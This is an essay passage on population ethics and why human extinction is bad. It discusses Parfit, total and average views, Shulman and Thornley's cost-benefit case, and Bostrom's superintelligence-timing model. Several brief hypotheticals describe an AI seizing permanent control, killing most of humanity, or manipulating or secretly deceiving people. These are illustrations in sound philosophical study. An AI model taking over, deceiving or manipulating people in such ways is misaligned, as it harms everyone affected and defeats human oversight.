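In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) test the assumption of recovery with three models of how people decide how many children to have. They grant, for the sake of argument, that value rises in proportion to the number of good lives.

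In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. A disaster leaves more resources for each survivor, so people have more children and the population returns to its old limit. Parfit's comparison also assumes a full recovery, but the other two models do not guarantee one. In one, social norms fix family size, so survivors do not have more children than before and the population stays smaller than it would have been without the disaster. The remaining model, named after the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, makes fertility depend on wealth and wages. A shortage of workers raises wages, so parents lose more pay when they spend time raising children. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, a disaster can permanently reduce the population by a larger proportion than it killed.

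They also consider disasters that destroy people and capital, such as factories, in equal proportion. Each survivor has as much capital as before, so the economic reasons for having children don't change, and neither does the birth rate. A war that destroyed 99% of both would leave humanity permanently 99% smaller. With r at 0.01, killing the first 99% is 99 times as bad as killing the last 1%, the same ratio as when only deaths counted.

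Alexandrie and Eden urge caution about their estimates, which depend on the causes of fertility staying stable far into the future. That seems unlikely over ten million years. Eighty million survivors whose numbers grew by 0.1% a year would reach eight billion in about 4,600 years, a tiny part of Sagan's ten million. A small change in family norms is enough for almost complete recovery, unless the population would otherwise have kept growing without limit. But the case for giving priority to preventing extinction relies on the population at least partly recovering, as Alexandrie and Eden say in their summary of the version published in 2025.

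Recovery may be harder after an AI disaster than after a war. A nuclear war ends when the missiles have landed, while an AI system that had killed 99% of humanity might remain in control of the planet. If it never let the survivors rebuild, most of humanity's future would already be lost after the first 99% of deaths, and killing the last 1% would add comparatively little to that loss.

### What different axiologies imply about Being Extinct

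Parfit's war combines Being Extinct with billions of violent deaths. The earlier case, in which everyone now alive lives out a good life and nobody has children, involves extinction without those deaths. In this case, the 8 billion people now alive have a lifetime welfare of 50 units each, the 100 billion who came before them had 10 each, and the 500 trillion who would have come after them would have had 40 each. The table compares this gentle extinction with humanity's survival.

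| View | How to compare the outcomes | Result of dying out |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 500 trillion × 40 | A loss of 20 quadrillion units |
| Critical-level, with the level at 20 | 500 trillion × (40 − 20) | A loss of 10 quadrillion units |
| Critical-level, with the level at 45 | 500 trillion × (40 − 45) | A gain of 2.5 quadrillion units |
| Average, ignoring past people | 50 if humanity dies out, about 40 if it survives | A gain of about 10 units in the average |
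| Average, including past people | About 13 if humanity dies out, about 40 if it survives | A loss of about 27 units in the average |
| Strict person-affecting | Nobody who ever exists is worse off | No loss |

The facts are the same in every row, and everyone involved has a good life, so whether Being Extinct is terrible, harmless or an improvement depends entirely on the axiology.

On critical-level views, an extra person makes the world better only if her welfare is above some fixed level. The main reason to set that level above zero is to avoid an implication of the total view, that for any population with excellent lives, some large enough population whose lives are all barely worth living would be better. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. With a critical level of 20, lives at 1 unit each count as minus 19, so adding more of them makes things worse. If lives under the permanent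 AI dictatorship are barely worth living, the dictatorship is slightly better than extinction on the total view, but far worse than extinction with a critical level of 20, and worse the longer it lasts.

On the average view, an outcome's value is the average welfare of the people in it. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) argue in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that the size of the future seems to matter little on this view only because most of the world's creatures are left out of the calculation. The usual reasoning is that a large future can raise the average only to roughly the level of the people in it, so adding further trillions makes little difference.

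The background population is everyone whose existence and welfare our choices don't affect, including past humans, past animals and any distant aliens. Suppose it has Z members with average welfare z, and we can add F people with average welfare f. Adding them changes the overall average by F × (f − z) ÷ (Z + F). If Z is much larger than F, Z + F barely changes as F grows, so adding twice as many people changes the average by almost twice as much. In practice, the average view then ranks outcomes as a critical-level view would, with z as the critical level.

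In the 2020 preprint of the paper, Tarsney and Thomas illustrate this by comparing securing a possible future population of 100 quadrillion, with an average welfare of 2, to raising the welfare of 10 billion present people from 1 to 1.5. On the average view, with no background population, securing the future is only about twice as good as raising present welfare. With 10 trillion background creatures whose welfare averages zero, it is about 4,000 times as good. Tarsney and Thomas reach roughly that number by counting only mammals since the end of the dinosaurs, then reducing the count to reflect their smaller brains and shorter lives. With a background population a thousand times larger than the possible future one, the ratio is about 40 million, almost exactly what the matching critical-level view gives.

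Someone who holds the average view may have as strong a reason to prevent extinction as a total utilitarian does, but only if the background population is worse off than our descendants would be. If the universe is full of aliens who live far better than humans ever will, human survival lowers the average, and on this view extinction would be an improvement. It is odd for how bad human extinction is to depend on the welfare of creatures in other galaxies. A defender of the average view could avoid this by counting only those whom our actions might affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the attractive idea that we have reason to make the world as a whole better.

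### The dispute over people who are never born

On a strict person-affecting view, dying out gently harms nobody. Beckstead and colleagues object that existence can clearly be bad for a person, as when a woman conceives a child she knows will suffer from painful diseases and die very young. They argue that if existence could harm people but never benefit them, having children would always be wrong, because every child runs some risk of a miserable life and no possible benefit could outweigh that risk.

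The conclusion is too strong, because children also benefit people who already exist, including their parents, and those benefits might outweigh a small risk of misery. But the objection does show that anyone who counts a possible child's misery as a reason against having her has to explain why her possible happiness isn't a reason in favour.

Parfit has a different objection, which he calls the Non-Identity Problem. If we choose a risky energy policy, it may cause a catastrophe centuries later. Like people born under the permanent dictatorship, the victims would never have existed without our choice, so if their lives were worth living, the policy wasn't worse for any of them. Parfit still thinks there must be a moral objection to the policy, and that it must rest on how many people live and how well, rather than on what is good or bad for particular people.

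Parfit admits that he has not found the principle that would explain the objection and also avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. He calls the missing theory Theory X. A couple of pages later, he makes his claim about extinction. This gives some support to people who want to discuss extinction without settling population axiology, because Parfit is confident of his conclusion without having a complete theory. But he relies on what the future would contain, so anyone who gives that no weight has no reason to agree with him.

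In later work Parfit suggested a compromise. We can't say that existing is better for someone than never existing, because if she had never existed she would have had no level of welfare to compare. But her life can still be good for her. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, use this distinction to argue that future people could have a claim on us to bring them into existence, against philosophers who think that moral theories based on what we owe to one another rule out such claims. They add that these claims need not be as strong as an existing person's claim to a benefit. Even claims thousands of times weaker would support Parfit's ranking if 500 trillion people had them.

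Some views imply that Being Extinct would be an improvement even if most future lives were happy. Suppose that for every 99 future people with a welfare of 40, one has a welfare of minus 40. On the total view, each group of a hundred contributes 3,920 units of welfare. If suffering counts for a hundred times as much as happiness, the 99 happy people contribute 3,960 and the one who suffers subtracts 4,000, so the group makes the world worse. David Benatar reaches a similar conclusion without assigning weights. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists who misses out. On his view, an empty world therefore avoids all the pain without the missing pleasure counting as a loss.

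In Appendix B of *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) considers total and average views and concludes that preventing extinction is still imperative, even allowing for theories on which it might not matter. Giving weight to several theories favours prevention if the alternatives to the total view are indifferent to extinction. Someone with a 10% belief in the total view and a 90% belief that Being Extinct is no loss has a reason to prevent it and no reason not to. But suffering-focused views are not indifferent. If some of the 90% goes to a view on which 500 trillion future lives would be a disaster, the size of the future strengthens the case against preventing extinction as well as the case for it.

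### Whether the future would be good

The total view doesn't guarantee that extinction is bad either, because the average future life might be worse than no life at all. The enormous numbers behind Parfit's argument would then count against it. On Sagan's figure, extinction would prevent 500 trillion such lives, which would outweigh the last 80 million deaths if each life were more than 0.000016% as bad as a death today. On the total view, the war that kills everyone would then be better than the war that kills 99%.

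Since nobody knows how the future will go, total utilitarians usually rely on its expected value. Suppose extinction is worth 0, and survival has a 70% chance of a happy future worth 100 and a 30% chance of a miserable one worth minus 100. The expected value of survival is 40, so extinction is a loss. If the miserable future is instead worth minus 300, the expected value is minus 20 and extinction is a gain, even though a happy future is still more than twice as likely. An analyst can therefore be right about which future is more likely and still be wrong about whether extinction is a loss, by misjudging how bad the less likely future would be. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a forum essay, similarly concludes that the value of preventing extinction depends mainly on such extreme outcomes.

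The essay also shows how animals complicate the estimate. If wild animals suffer more than they flourish, and would keep doing so, the end of all life on Earth might be an improvement. But if humans died out and left the animals behind, the only species that could relieve their suffering would be gone. Whether an AI catastrophe was a loss on the total view would also depend on whether the AI destroyed nature along with us and whether it had welfare of its own.

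The Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how societies extend their moral concern, has published an argument that humanity should make sure its future is worth living in before it spreads through space. The argument distinguishes population risks, which affect how many individuals there will be, from quality risks, which affect how well their lives go. Extinction is the most extreme population risk. Preventing extinction and improving the future can overlap, because some kinds of AI safety work also reduce quality risks.

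Attitudes to risk can also change the verdict, even when the probabilities and values stay the same. Pettigrew points out in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?* that most things we could do to make a long happy future more likely also make a long miserable one more likely, though by less. Someone who maximises expected value can accept that, but a risk-averse person gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. In the example with futures worth 100 and minus 100, they could simply double the weight on the miserable future from 30% to 60%, leaving 40% for the happy one. Survival is then worth minus 20, and extinction looks better.

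Pettigrew argues that morality requires aversion to risk, and he presents the result as a challenge to longtermism. A longtermist can answer by rejecting that requirement, or by holding that we must not kill people even to prevent a miserable future. But a rule against killing gives no reason to regret an extinction in which nobody dies early.

The future may not have an expected value. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that our evidence supports a probability distribution over future values that resembles the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose extremes shrink too slowly for it to have an average. The very good outcomes contribute an infinite positive amount and the very bad ones an infinite negative amount, so their sum is undefined. The usual rule of comparing expected values would then be unable to rank survival against extinction. Wilkinson doesn't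 conclude that extinction is harmless, because he proposes a new rule that he thinks can rescue the case for longtermism. But the rescue relies on another contested theory, about how to make decisions.

Most people who write about extinction think the future is worth protecting. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that some are less sure, and that Parfit discussed the question in the last book he published in his lifetime.

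### Extinction as the benchmark for lost value

Greaves supplies the benchmark that a value-loss measure needs by defining the value of humanity's future as what we would lose if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. Let C be the value of the world if humanity continues as expected, X its value after immediate painless extinction, and E its value after some other event. The value of the future is C − X, and the fraction that the event destroys is:

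(C − E) ÷ (C − X)

With the earlier figures for the dictatorship (C is 100, X is 0 and E is 10), the answer is again 90%. Adding 1,000 to all three values doesn't change the answer, because the formula uses only differences. Analysts therefore don't need to agree on how good an empty world is. Greaves includes humanity's effects on other animals in C − X, but leaves out anything that doesn't depend on whether humanity continues, such as the pleasures of aliens we never affect.

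Immediate, painless extinction destroys 100% of the future's value by definition. A violent extinction can destroy slightly more because it adds suffering, and a dictatorship destroys more than 100% if it is worse than an empty world.

People who say extinction is specially bad because of the lost future are also appealing to the difference C − X. If that difference is vast and positive, extinction is an enormous loss and a sensible standard for judging other catastrophes. A critic who rejects the value-loss measure because it depends on a population axiology can't use Parfit's argument to explain why extinction deserves its own category, since that argument depends on one too.

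Even painless extinction kills everyone now alive, so C − X need not be zero on a person-affecting view. If death harms the person who dies, and 8 billion people have an average of 40 good years left, extinction costs them 320 billion years of life. On the total view, Sagan's 500 trillion future people add 50 quadrillion years, over 150,000 times as much. Both calculations count immediate painless extinction as a loss of 100% of the future's value, but the size of that loss differs enormously. An analyst who reports only that AI would destroy 14% of the future's value in expectation therefore hasn't specified how much value would be lost.

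If the future would be bad on balance, the formula gives perverse results. Let C be −100 and X be 0, and suppose an event relieves most of the future's misery and raises the world's value to −10. The formula gives −90 / −100, so the event counts as destroying 90% of the future's value even though it is a great improvement.

Greaves recognizes that the benchmark depends on extinction being enormously bad, which she assumes "for simplicity". Without that assumption, she writes, a definition of existential catastrophe would need a different benchmark, and the right one would probably depend on why extinction wasn't so bad. If the reason were the harm humans do to other animals, for example, she suggests counting only the value of human lives. That would make the measure's total positive again, but only by ignoring the harm that had made extinction seem acceptable.

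## The case that the deaths alone make extinction bad enough

Someone who gives the lost future no weight can still think extinction is the worst thing AI could do, because no other disaster would kill as many people. If the deaths alone are reason enough to worry, people who warn about extinction don't need a population axiology to explain their concern.

Torres argues that we can describe everything bad about a violent extinction in ordinary moral terms such as pain, murder and lives cut short. The word "extinction" adds only that the death toll is the highest possible. On this view, an AI that killed everyone would do something terrible for the same reasons as an AI that killed a thousand people, but it would kill eight million times as many.

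Equivalence theorists add that most of us badly underrate a death toll of that size. Psychologists call one cause psychic numbing, the tendency to feel less for victims as their number grows. Torres points out that a fourth victim in a murder spree feels like a significant addition, while one more death in a war that has killed nearly two million people doesn't. Torres suggests breaking large numbers into smaller ones, so that a million deaths becomes ten groups of 100,000. Historians estimate that the Second World War killed roughly 70 to 85 million people, so killing everyone alive today would cause about as many deaths as a hundred such wars.

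This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks equivalence theorists take extinction lightly. But it doesn't explain why somebody would agree with Parfit that killing the last 1% of people is worse than killing the first 99%, since psychic numbing should make the two wars in his comparison feel much alike.

### Knowing that everything is ending

The end of humanity might also hurt the people living through it in ways that other disasters don't. Torres thinks that knowing humanity was ending could cause despair and panic beyond what other catastrophes cause, and calls this the no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis. Mary Shelley explored the idea in her 1826 novel *The Last Man*, whose narrator outlives everyone else in a plague and is crushed by loneliness. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that many people would also lose their attachment to much of what they now value.

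All of this suffering happens to living people, so an equivalence theorist can count it, but it probably adds little to the total. By the earlier estimate, the deaths alone take away 320 billion years of life. If the 8 billion victims knew for a year that the end was coming, and that year was bad enough to cancel out a good one, their suffering would add the equivalent of 8 billion years, or 2.5%. If everyone died within a week, as in one of Torres's scenarios, the same level of misery would add about 0.05%.

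The extra suffering also depends on what people believe. An AI that killed everyone without warning would cause none of it, while a false but convincing report that humanity was doomed could cause a great deal. So the thesis implies that some extinctions are worse than their death tolls alone would make them, but it doesn't support the further-loss theorists' view that the last death is far worse than any earlier one.

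### Two theories behind the equivalence view

The philosopher Jan Narveson gave the view a utilitarian basis in 1967. He thought that happiness matters because it is good for people, so we have reason to make people happy but not to create more happy people. A couple who decide not to have a child who would be happy leave nobody worse off. If every couple made the same choice, humanity would die out, and Narveson concluded that we have no duty to prevent this.

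Narveson agreed that we should not have a child who is bound to be miserable, so he faces the earlier question of why possible misery counts and possible happiness does not. The question is harder to answer when applied to the whole future. If one in a thousand of Sagan's 500 trillion future people were miserable, Narveson would have to count 500 billion miserable lives against human survival and none of the happy lives in its favor. Unless the interests of people now alive outweigh all that misery, Being Extinct would be an improvement, as pro-extinctionists hold. Narveson could avoid this conclusion by giving possible misery no weight either, but then he would have no objection on the child's behalf to conceiving someone who will only suffer.

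Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017) starts from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds roughly that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause pain and early death, and traumatise the people who saw it coming. She argues that only the pain, the deaths and the trauma give anyone grounds to reject a principle that allows extinction. People who never exist have no standpoint from which to object. She concludes that an extinction with no "involuntary negative impacts on current people's interests" would not be wrong.

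Contractualism easily explains why it is wrong to build or use an AI that murders everyone, since each victim has an overwhelming complaint. But contractualists usually compare one person's complaint with another's, without adding them up. On this view, eight billion people who each face death have no stronger complaint than eight people would. Contractualists can let numbers count in some ways, for example as a tie-breaker between equally strong complaints, but anyone who says extinction is terrible because of its death toll needs to add up deaths, as governments routinely do.

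### What governments should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley use a government's own methods to argue that it should spend far more on preventing catastrophes, even if it gives no weight to future generations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They put the risk of one in the next hundred years at 17% or more, combining estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. On these figures, an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

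The calculation is meant to count only deaths, but its 10% for AI is Ord's estimate of existential risk, which measures lost potential and so includes takeovers that people survive. If such takeovers made up half of that 10%, the combined risk would fall to about 12.5%, and each American's risk over the decade to about 0.7%.

Shulman and Thornley use the value of a statistical life to put a price on the deaths. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million. Economists estimate what people would pay by asking them, or by looking at what they spend on bicycle helmets and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million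 to $16.5 million.

Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below 9 billion, a disaster that kills 5 billion gives each American at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying, so the programme lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. The benefit is then:

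- 330 million people × 0.055% = 181,500 American lives saved in expectation
- 181,500 lives × $7 million = $1.27 trillion
- $1.27 trillion, discounted at 7% a year for ten years = $646 billion

The programme passes the test even though these figures use the lowest value of life and a high discount rate, and assume that all costs come at the start and all benefits at the end. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone is about $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. The benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost, if that reduction is combined with the department's main value of life and a 3% discount rate.

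The weakest number is the estimated 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Nobody has measured it. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our evidence about our own, and they find it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On the cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, so a sceptic who thinks the true effect is half the estimate could reject it.

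Spending on AI alone can be justified by a much smaller reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. Extinction would kill all 330 million Americans, so with the same value of life and discount rate, this spending is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction over the decade by about 1 in 117,000.

The method is limited because people's willingness to pay for small reductions in risk is weak evidence of what they would pay to remove a large one. At $7 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $70,000 to each American, or $280,000 for a family of four, which most families don't have. The programme avoids this problem because it would cost about $1,200 per person over ten years.

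The economist Charles Jones (2016) gives another reason for people to spend more on safety as they grow richer. According to the paper that introduces Bostrom's argument about timing, discussed below, Jones reasons that extra consumption is worth less and less to a rich society while extra years of life keep their value, so it can be best to restrain growth or redirect innovation towards saving lives. This reasoning doesn't require any concern for people who may never exist.

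Shulman and Thornley argue, without denying that future generations matter, that a policy based on their overwhelming importance would demand extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject it. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as such a policy would, because the most effective measures already pass the cost-benefit test and further measures do less. For example, if two measures would each halve the risk from engineered pathogens when used alone, adding the second to the first removes only a quarter of the original risk.

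### Giving up special badness

The programme's threshold is 5 billion deaths, and if a disaster kills everybody, the calculation changes only in that the toll is higher. An equivalence theorist can accept this, but it makes extinction just the highest point on a scale of death tolls. By this measure, a disaster that kills 99% of humanity is 99% as bad as one that kills everyone, so the theorist must give up the claim that extinction is specially bad.

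If only the deaths matter, the probability of extinction is a much less useful measure of AI risk. Suppose one AI project has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and another has a 5% chance of killing exactly half of humanity. The expected number of deaths is 80 million for the first project and 200 million for the second. Someone who thinks only the deaths matter should be two and a half times as worried about the second project, even though only the first could cause extinction. If they want a single number for AI risk, they should use expected deaths.

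A government could fund a shelter where a small group might survive a global catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. If the shelter held 10,000 people and had a 1% chance of saving them, it would save 100 lives in expectation, worth $700 million at $7 million each. If only those lives count, a road-safety scheme that saved 100 people would be worth just as much. To someone who shares Parfit's view, the shelter is worth far more, because all future generations could descend from its occupants.

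Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund some refuges anyway. They suggest that cost-benefit analysis should include what citizens are willing to pay to uphold their moral commitments, and calculate that $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion. That is a sensible compromise for a democracy, but it justifies the spending by bringing back concern for the future as a preference of some taxpayers.

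Counting expected deaths also gives the wrong result for the permanent AI dictatorship, in which nobody dies early but eight billion living people lose their freedom. An equivalence theorist has good reason to care about that loss. A better measure for such a theorist would be expected harm to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. But using this measure requires a view about how bad oppression is compared with death, so it loses some of the simplicity that made counting deaths attractive.

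### Painless and voluntary extinction

Counting deaths also requires a view about why death is bad. Suppose a superintelligent AI kills everyone instantly, painlessly and without warning. Epicurus held that death does not harm the person who dies, because she no longer exists to suffer it. An equivalence theorist who agrees with him would find nothing bad in this extinction. Torres notes that an equivalence theorist who rejects his view can still regard it as very bad, because it takes away everything the victims had left to live for. Most people disagree with Epicurus, so this is not a practical obstacle to warning about extinction. But the equivalence view still depends on a contested theory of value, even though it avoids population axiology.

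Voluntary extinction is a harder test for equivalence theorists, because nobody dies early. They have no objection if an AI honestly persuades everyone to stop having children, as in the earlier example. If the AI manipulated people into it, they could object to the manipulation, but they would object just as much if it had manipulated people into something unrelated that was equally bad for them.

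The agreement need not be unanimous. Torres cites estimates of the smallest self-sustaining population that range from 150 people to 40,000. Suppose everyone refuses to have children except 100 people, who dearly want humanity to continue but are too few to sustain it. A contractualist would probably have to let humanity end, even though the extinction wouldn't be voluntary for those 100 and Finneron-Burns's condition might therefore seem to rule it out. Any principle that saved humanity would require unwilling people to have children, and they could reject that principle on much stronger grounds.

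Old age could also be miserable for billions of people in the last generation, with no one younger to grow food or nurse the sick. Benatar recognises this problem and suggests a phased extinction, in which people have some children to spare the final generation the worst. If each woman had one child on average, the population would halve every generation. Starting from 8 billion, it would fall below 150 after about 26 generations, or nearly 800 years. An equivalence theorist can prefer this slow decline to the sudden one because it involves less suffering, but not because humanity lasts longer.

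Anyone who would regret even the slow decline must have some reason other than the deaths for wanting humanity to continue. That reason might be the happiness of future people, or something unrelated to their welfare.

### Longer lives as a reason to take the risk

The roughly 8 billion people alive today will almost certainly all die within 150 years, with or without AI. A count of deaths can therefore distinguish between outcomes only if it stops at some earlier date. The alternative is to count the years of life that people lose, which means also counting any years they gain.

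Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, follows this reasoning to an uncomfortable conclusion. He considers only the interests of people alive today and compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Without it, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left. If it goes well, medicine abolishes ageing and everyone faces the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. For a risk of death x, building superintelligence raises life expectancy if:

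(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people would otherwise have had.

The break-even risk depends heavily on how much life people stand to gain and how they value it. The last row of this table is worked out from Bostrom's assumptions, with a constant yearly chance of death before and after the launch.

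| Years left without superintelligence | Years left if it goes well | How people value the years | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,400 | All years equally | 97.1% |
| 40 | 60 | All years equally | 33.3% |
| 40 | 60 | Years after the launch are twice as good | 66.7% |
| 40 | 1,400 | Each year's delay lowers a year's value by 3% | About 44% |

Discounting by 3% a year more than halves the acceptable risk because most of the 1,400 years are so far off that they count for almost nothing. Even so, an analyst who cares only about the living could accept odds of survival not much better than even.

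Developers don't have to choose between launching AI now and never launching it. They could wait while researchers make it safer, but people would go on dying in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, a person with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying each year, and waiting is worthwhile only while each extra year improves the odds of a safe launch by more than that. Suppose the initial risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. The first year's research raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a relative improvement of 2.5%. That is about equal to the yearly chance of dying, and the table of delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best wait of only eight months. If the initial risk is 50%, the best wait is over nine years, and if it is 5%, there is no reason to wait at all.

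Bostrom also considers people who would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Their risk aversion somewhat lengthens the wait before launch. He then assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system, which favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it widely. He thinks the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the wait.

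Other models he cites give similar results. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so giving them better safety techniques may not always make the world safer. Jones (2024) studied how long a planner should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom, the answer depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the planner will accept much more risk if the AI also helps people live longer.

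### Replies to Bostrom

In a blog post, *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly favouring speed and calls such a position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. On Bostrom's account, people Häggström's age should be less willing to wait than the young, so his reaction shows that people's views on AI don't simply follow from how many years they have left.

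A commenter on the forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that counting years of life ignores much of what living people want, such as happy lives for their children, a world they understand, and for the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but answered that while concern for children favours waiting, people also care about their ageing parents, and that AI might help people understand the world better. He left the wish for the world not to end to a separate analysis of existential risk. People who have that wish lose something in an extinction besides their own remaining years. An equivalence theorist can count their distress while they are alive, but would find it harder to count a wish that fails only after everyone is dead.

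Another commenter argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk everything on "extremely tenuous chances of immortality", and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. This overstates the problem, since a gamble on living 1,400 years needs at least a 3% chance of success to beat the 40 years people already have. But on this way of counting, a generation offered a 5% chance should have taken it. We can be glad that none did, but an equivalence theorist has to accept that if the gamble had failed, we would have lost nothing, because we would never have existed.

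A further objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his simple model could stand for the expected share of humanity that the launch kills. Suppose launching superintelligence were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% their 1,400 years. The 240 million survivors would have 336 billion years of life between them, more than the 320 billion that all 8 billion people would have had without the launch. Judged by total years of life, the launch would be the better choice, though nearly everyone would regard it as mass murder.

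A contractualist can reject it, at least if we know who will die, because each of the 7.76 billion victims has a complaint that no survivor's extra centuries of life could outweigh. She can less clearly reject Bostrom's original gamble, in which everyone faces the same odds and, on his figures, can expect a longer life. She might say that nobody may impose such a risk on people who refuse it. Other equivalence theorists could give more weight to preventing suffering and early death than to extending life, and Torres thinks suffering counts for more than happiness.

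Bostrom doesn't claim that considering only existing people is the correct approach. He told the first commenter that it might be one part of a more complex view, and he writes in the paper that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He also lists ways a badly designed pause could backfire, including by driving research underground or becoming permanent.

His figures still show that people who care only about the living can't decide whether to build superintelligence from the probability of extinction alone. Suppose two equivalence theorists agree that building it now carries a 40% risk of killing everyone. If one expects a successful launch to give people 1,400 years of life and values all those years equally, she should support it, while the other, who expects only 60 years, should oppose it.

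## Reasons to preserve humanity that do not count future people's welfare

Mogensen asks why extinction seems so much worse than the billions of deaths that will happen anyway. The obvious difference is that when people die, they normally leave others behind. A total utilitarian cares about those others because of how happy they will be. But we can want later generations to exist for other reasons, much as a woman can want her native language to survive without thinking its speakers are happier than anyone else.

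If one of these other reasons is good enough, people could regard extinction as especially bad without adding up the welfare of trillions of possible people.

### Scheffler on our need for later generations

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler starts his 2013 book *Death and the Afterlife* by asking readers to imagine that they will live long lives and die peacefully, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. In a variant taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone becomes infertile, so humanity dies out without anyone dying early. Scheffler expects that in both cases people would find much of what they do less worthwhile. A researcher might give up on a cancer treatment that was forty years away, and even a novelist who needed only a year to complete her book might wonder why she should finish it.

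Yet novelists keep writing even though we already know that almost everybody now alive will be dead in a century or so. Scheffler concludes that we depend more on the existence of later people, most of whom we will never meet, than on our own survival. He doesn't deny that people are terrified of death. But in a passage in *Death and the Afterlife*, Boston Review's review of his book, he says that the end of the human race would do far more than their own deaths to undermine people's ability to treat other things as mattering.

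An AI could prevent this gloom by keeping the coming extinction secret, but Scheffler would still have a reason to object. He thinks valuing something normally includes wanting it to last, so people who value music or a religious tradition have a reason to want others to carry it on. In later work he adds a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's attachments. As Fanciullo (2024) explains in *Why prevent human extinction?*, Scheffler thinks the value of humanity itself gives us reason to extend the chain of generations indefinitely, in conditions that allow people to flourish.

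On this account, extinction ends the continuing human life in which the things people value have a place. The account needs no population axiology, because a tradition can survive among ten million people as well as among ten billion. It also relies less on guesses about the far future, since a composer can be satisfied if people play her music for a few centuries. But it doesn't avoid the question of whose values to use. Someone who thinks human life is mostly misery may not want it to continue, and Scheffler's only answer to that person is that humanity is valuable regardless of how anyone feels about it.

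### Frick on humanity's final value

Johann Frick defends that claim while agreeing with Narveson that we have no reason to create people just because they would be happy. His doctoral dissertation, *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* (2014), compares having children with making promises. You have a reason to keep a promise you have made, but no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. Similarly, Frick thinks our reasons to make people's lives go well apply only if those people exist.

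Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, then gives a separate argument for keeping humanity going:

1. Some things have final value, which means they are valuable for their own sake, whatever use they are to anyone. Examples include natural wonders, cultures and great works of art.
2. If such a thing can last, valuing it properly includes wanting it to last. It doesn't include wanting more things of the same kind.
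3. Humanity has final value because of its unique capacities, including complex language, sensitivity to moral reasons, and the ability to create art and science.
4. We therefore have a moral reason to make sure that humanity survives, but no reason to make it more numerous.

The second step is the most open to doubt. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard pointed out to Frick that we can fully value a concert without wanting it to go on forever. Frick suggests that we savour things that are meant to pass and cherish things that can last if we look after them. A critic might reply that humanity is like the concert, since it will also end eventually. Even so, most of us would object if somebody stopped a concert halfway through.

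In *'Humanity'*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns raises a different objection to Frick's account. The Great Sphinx of Giza can last for thousands of years without anyone building another, but humans die, so humanity lasts only if people have children. She argues that if respecting humans doesn't commit us to creating more of them, Frick's account permits extinction, a result he told her he doesn't intend.

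Frick could reply with her own comparison, that humanity is less like the Sphinx than like a forest. Anyone who wants a forest to last has to replace the trees that die, but needn't want a bigger forest. Likewise, Frick could say that each generation has a reason to have some children for the sake of humanity, even if it has no reason to have them for the children's own sake. This doesn't settle how many people it takes to make up humanity.

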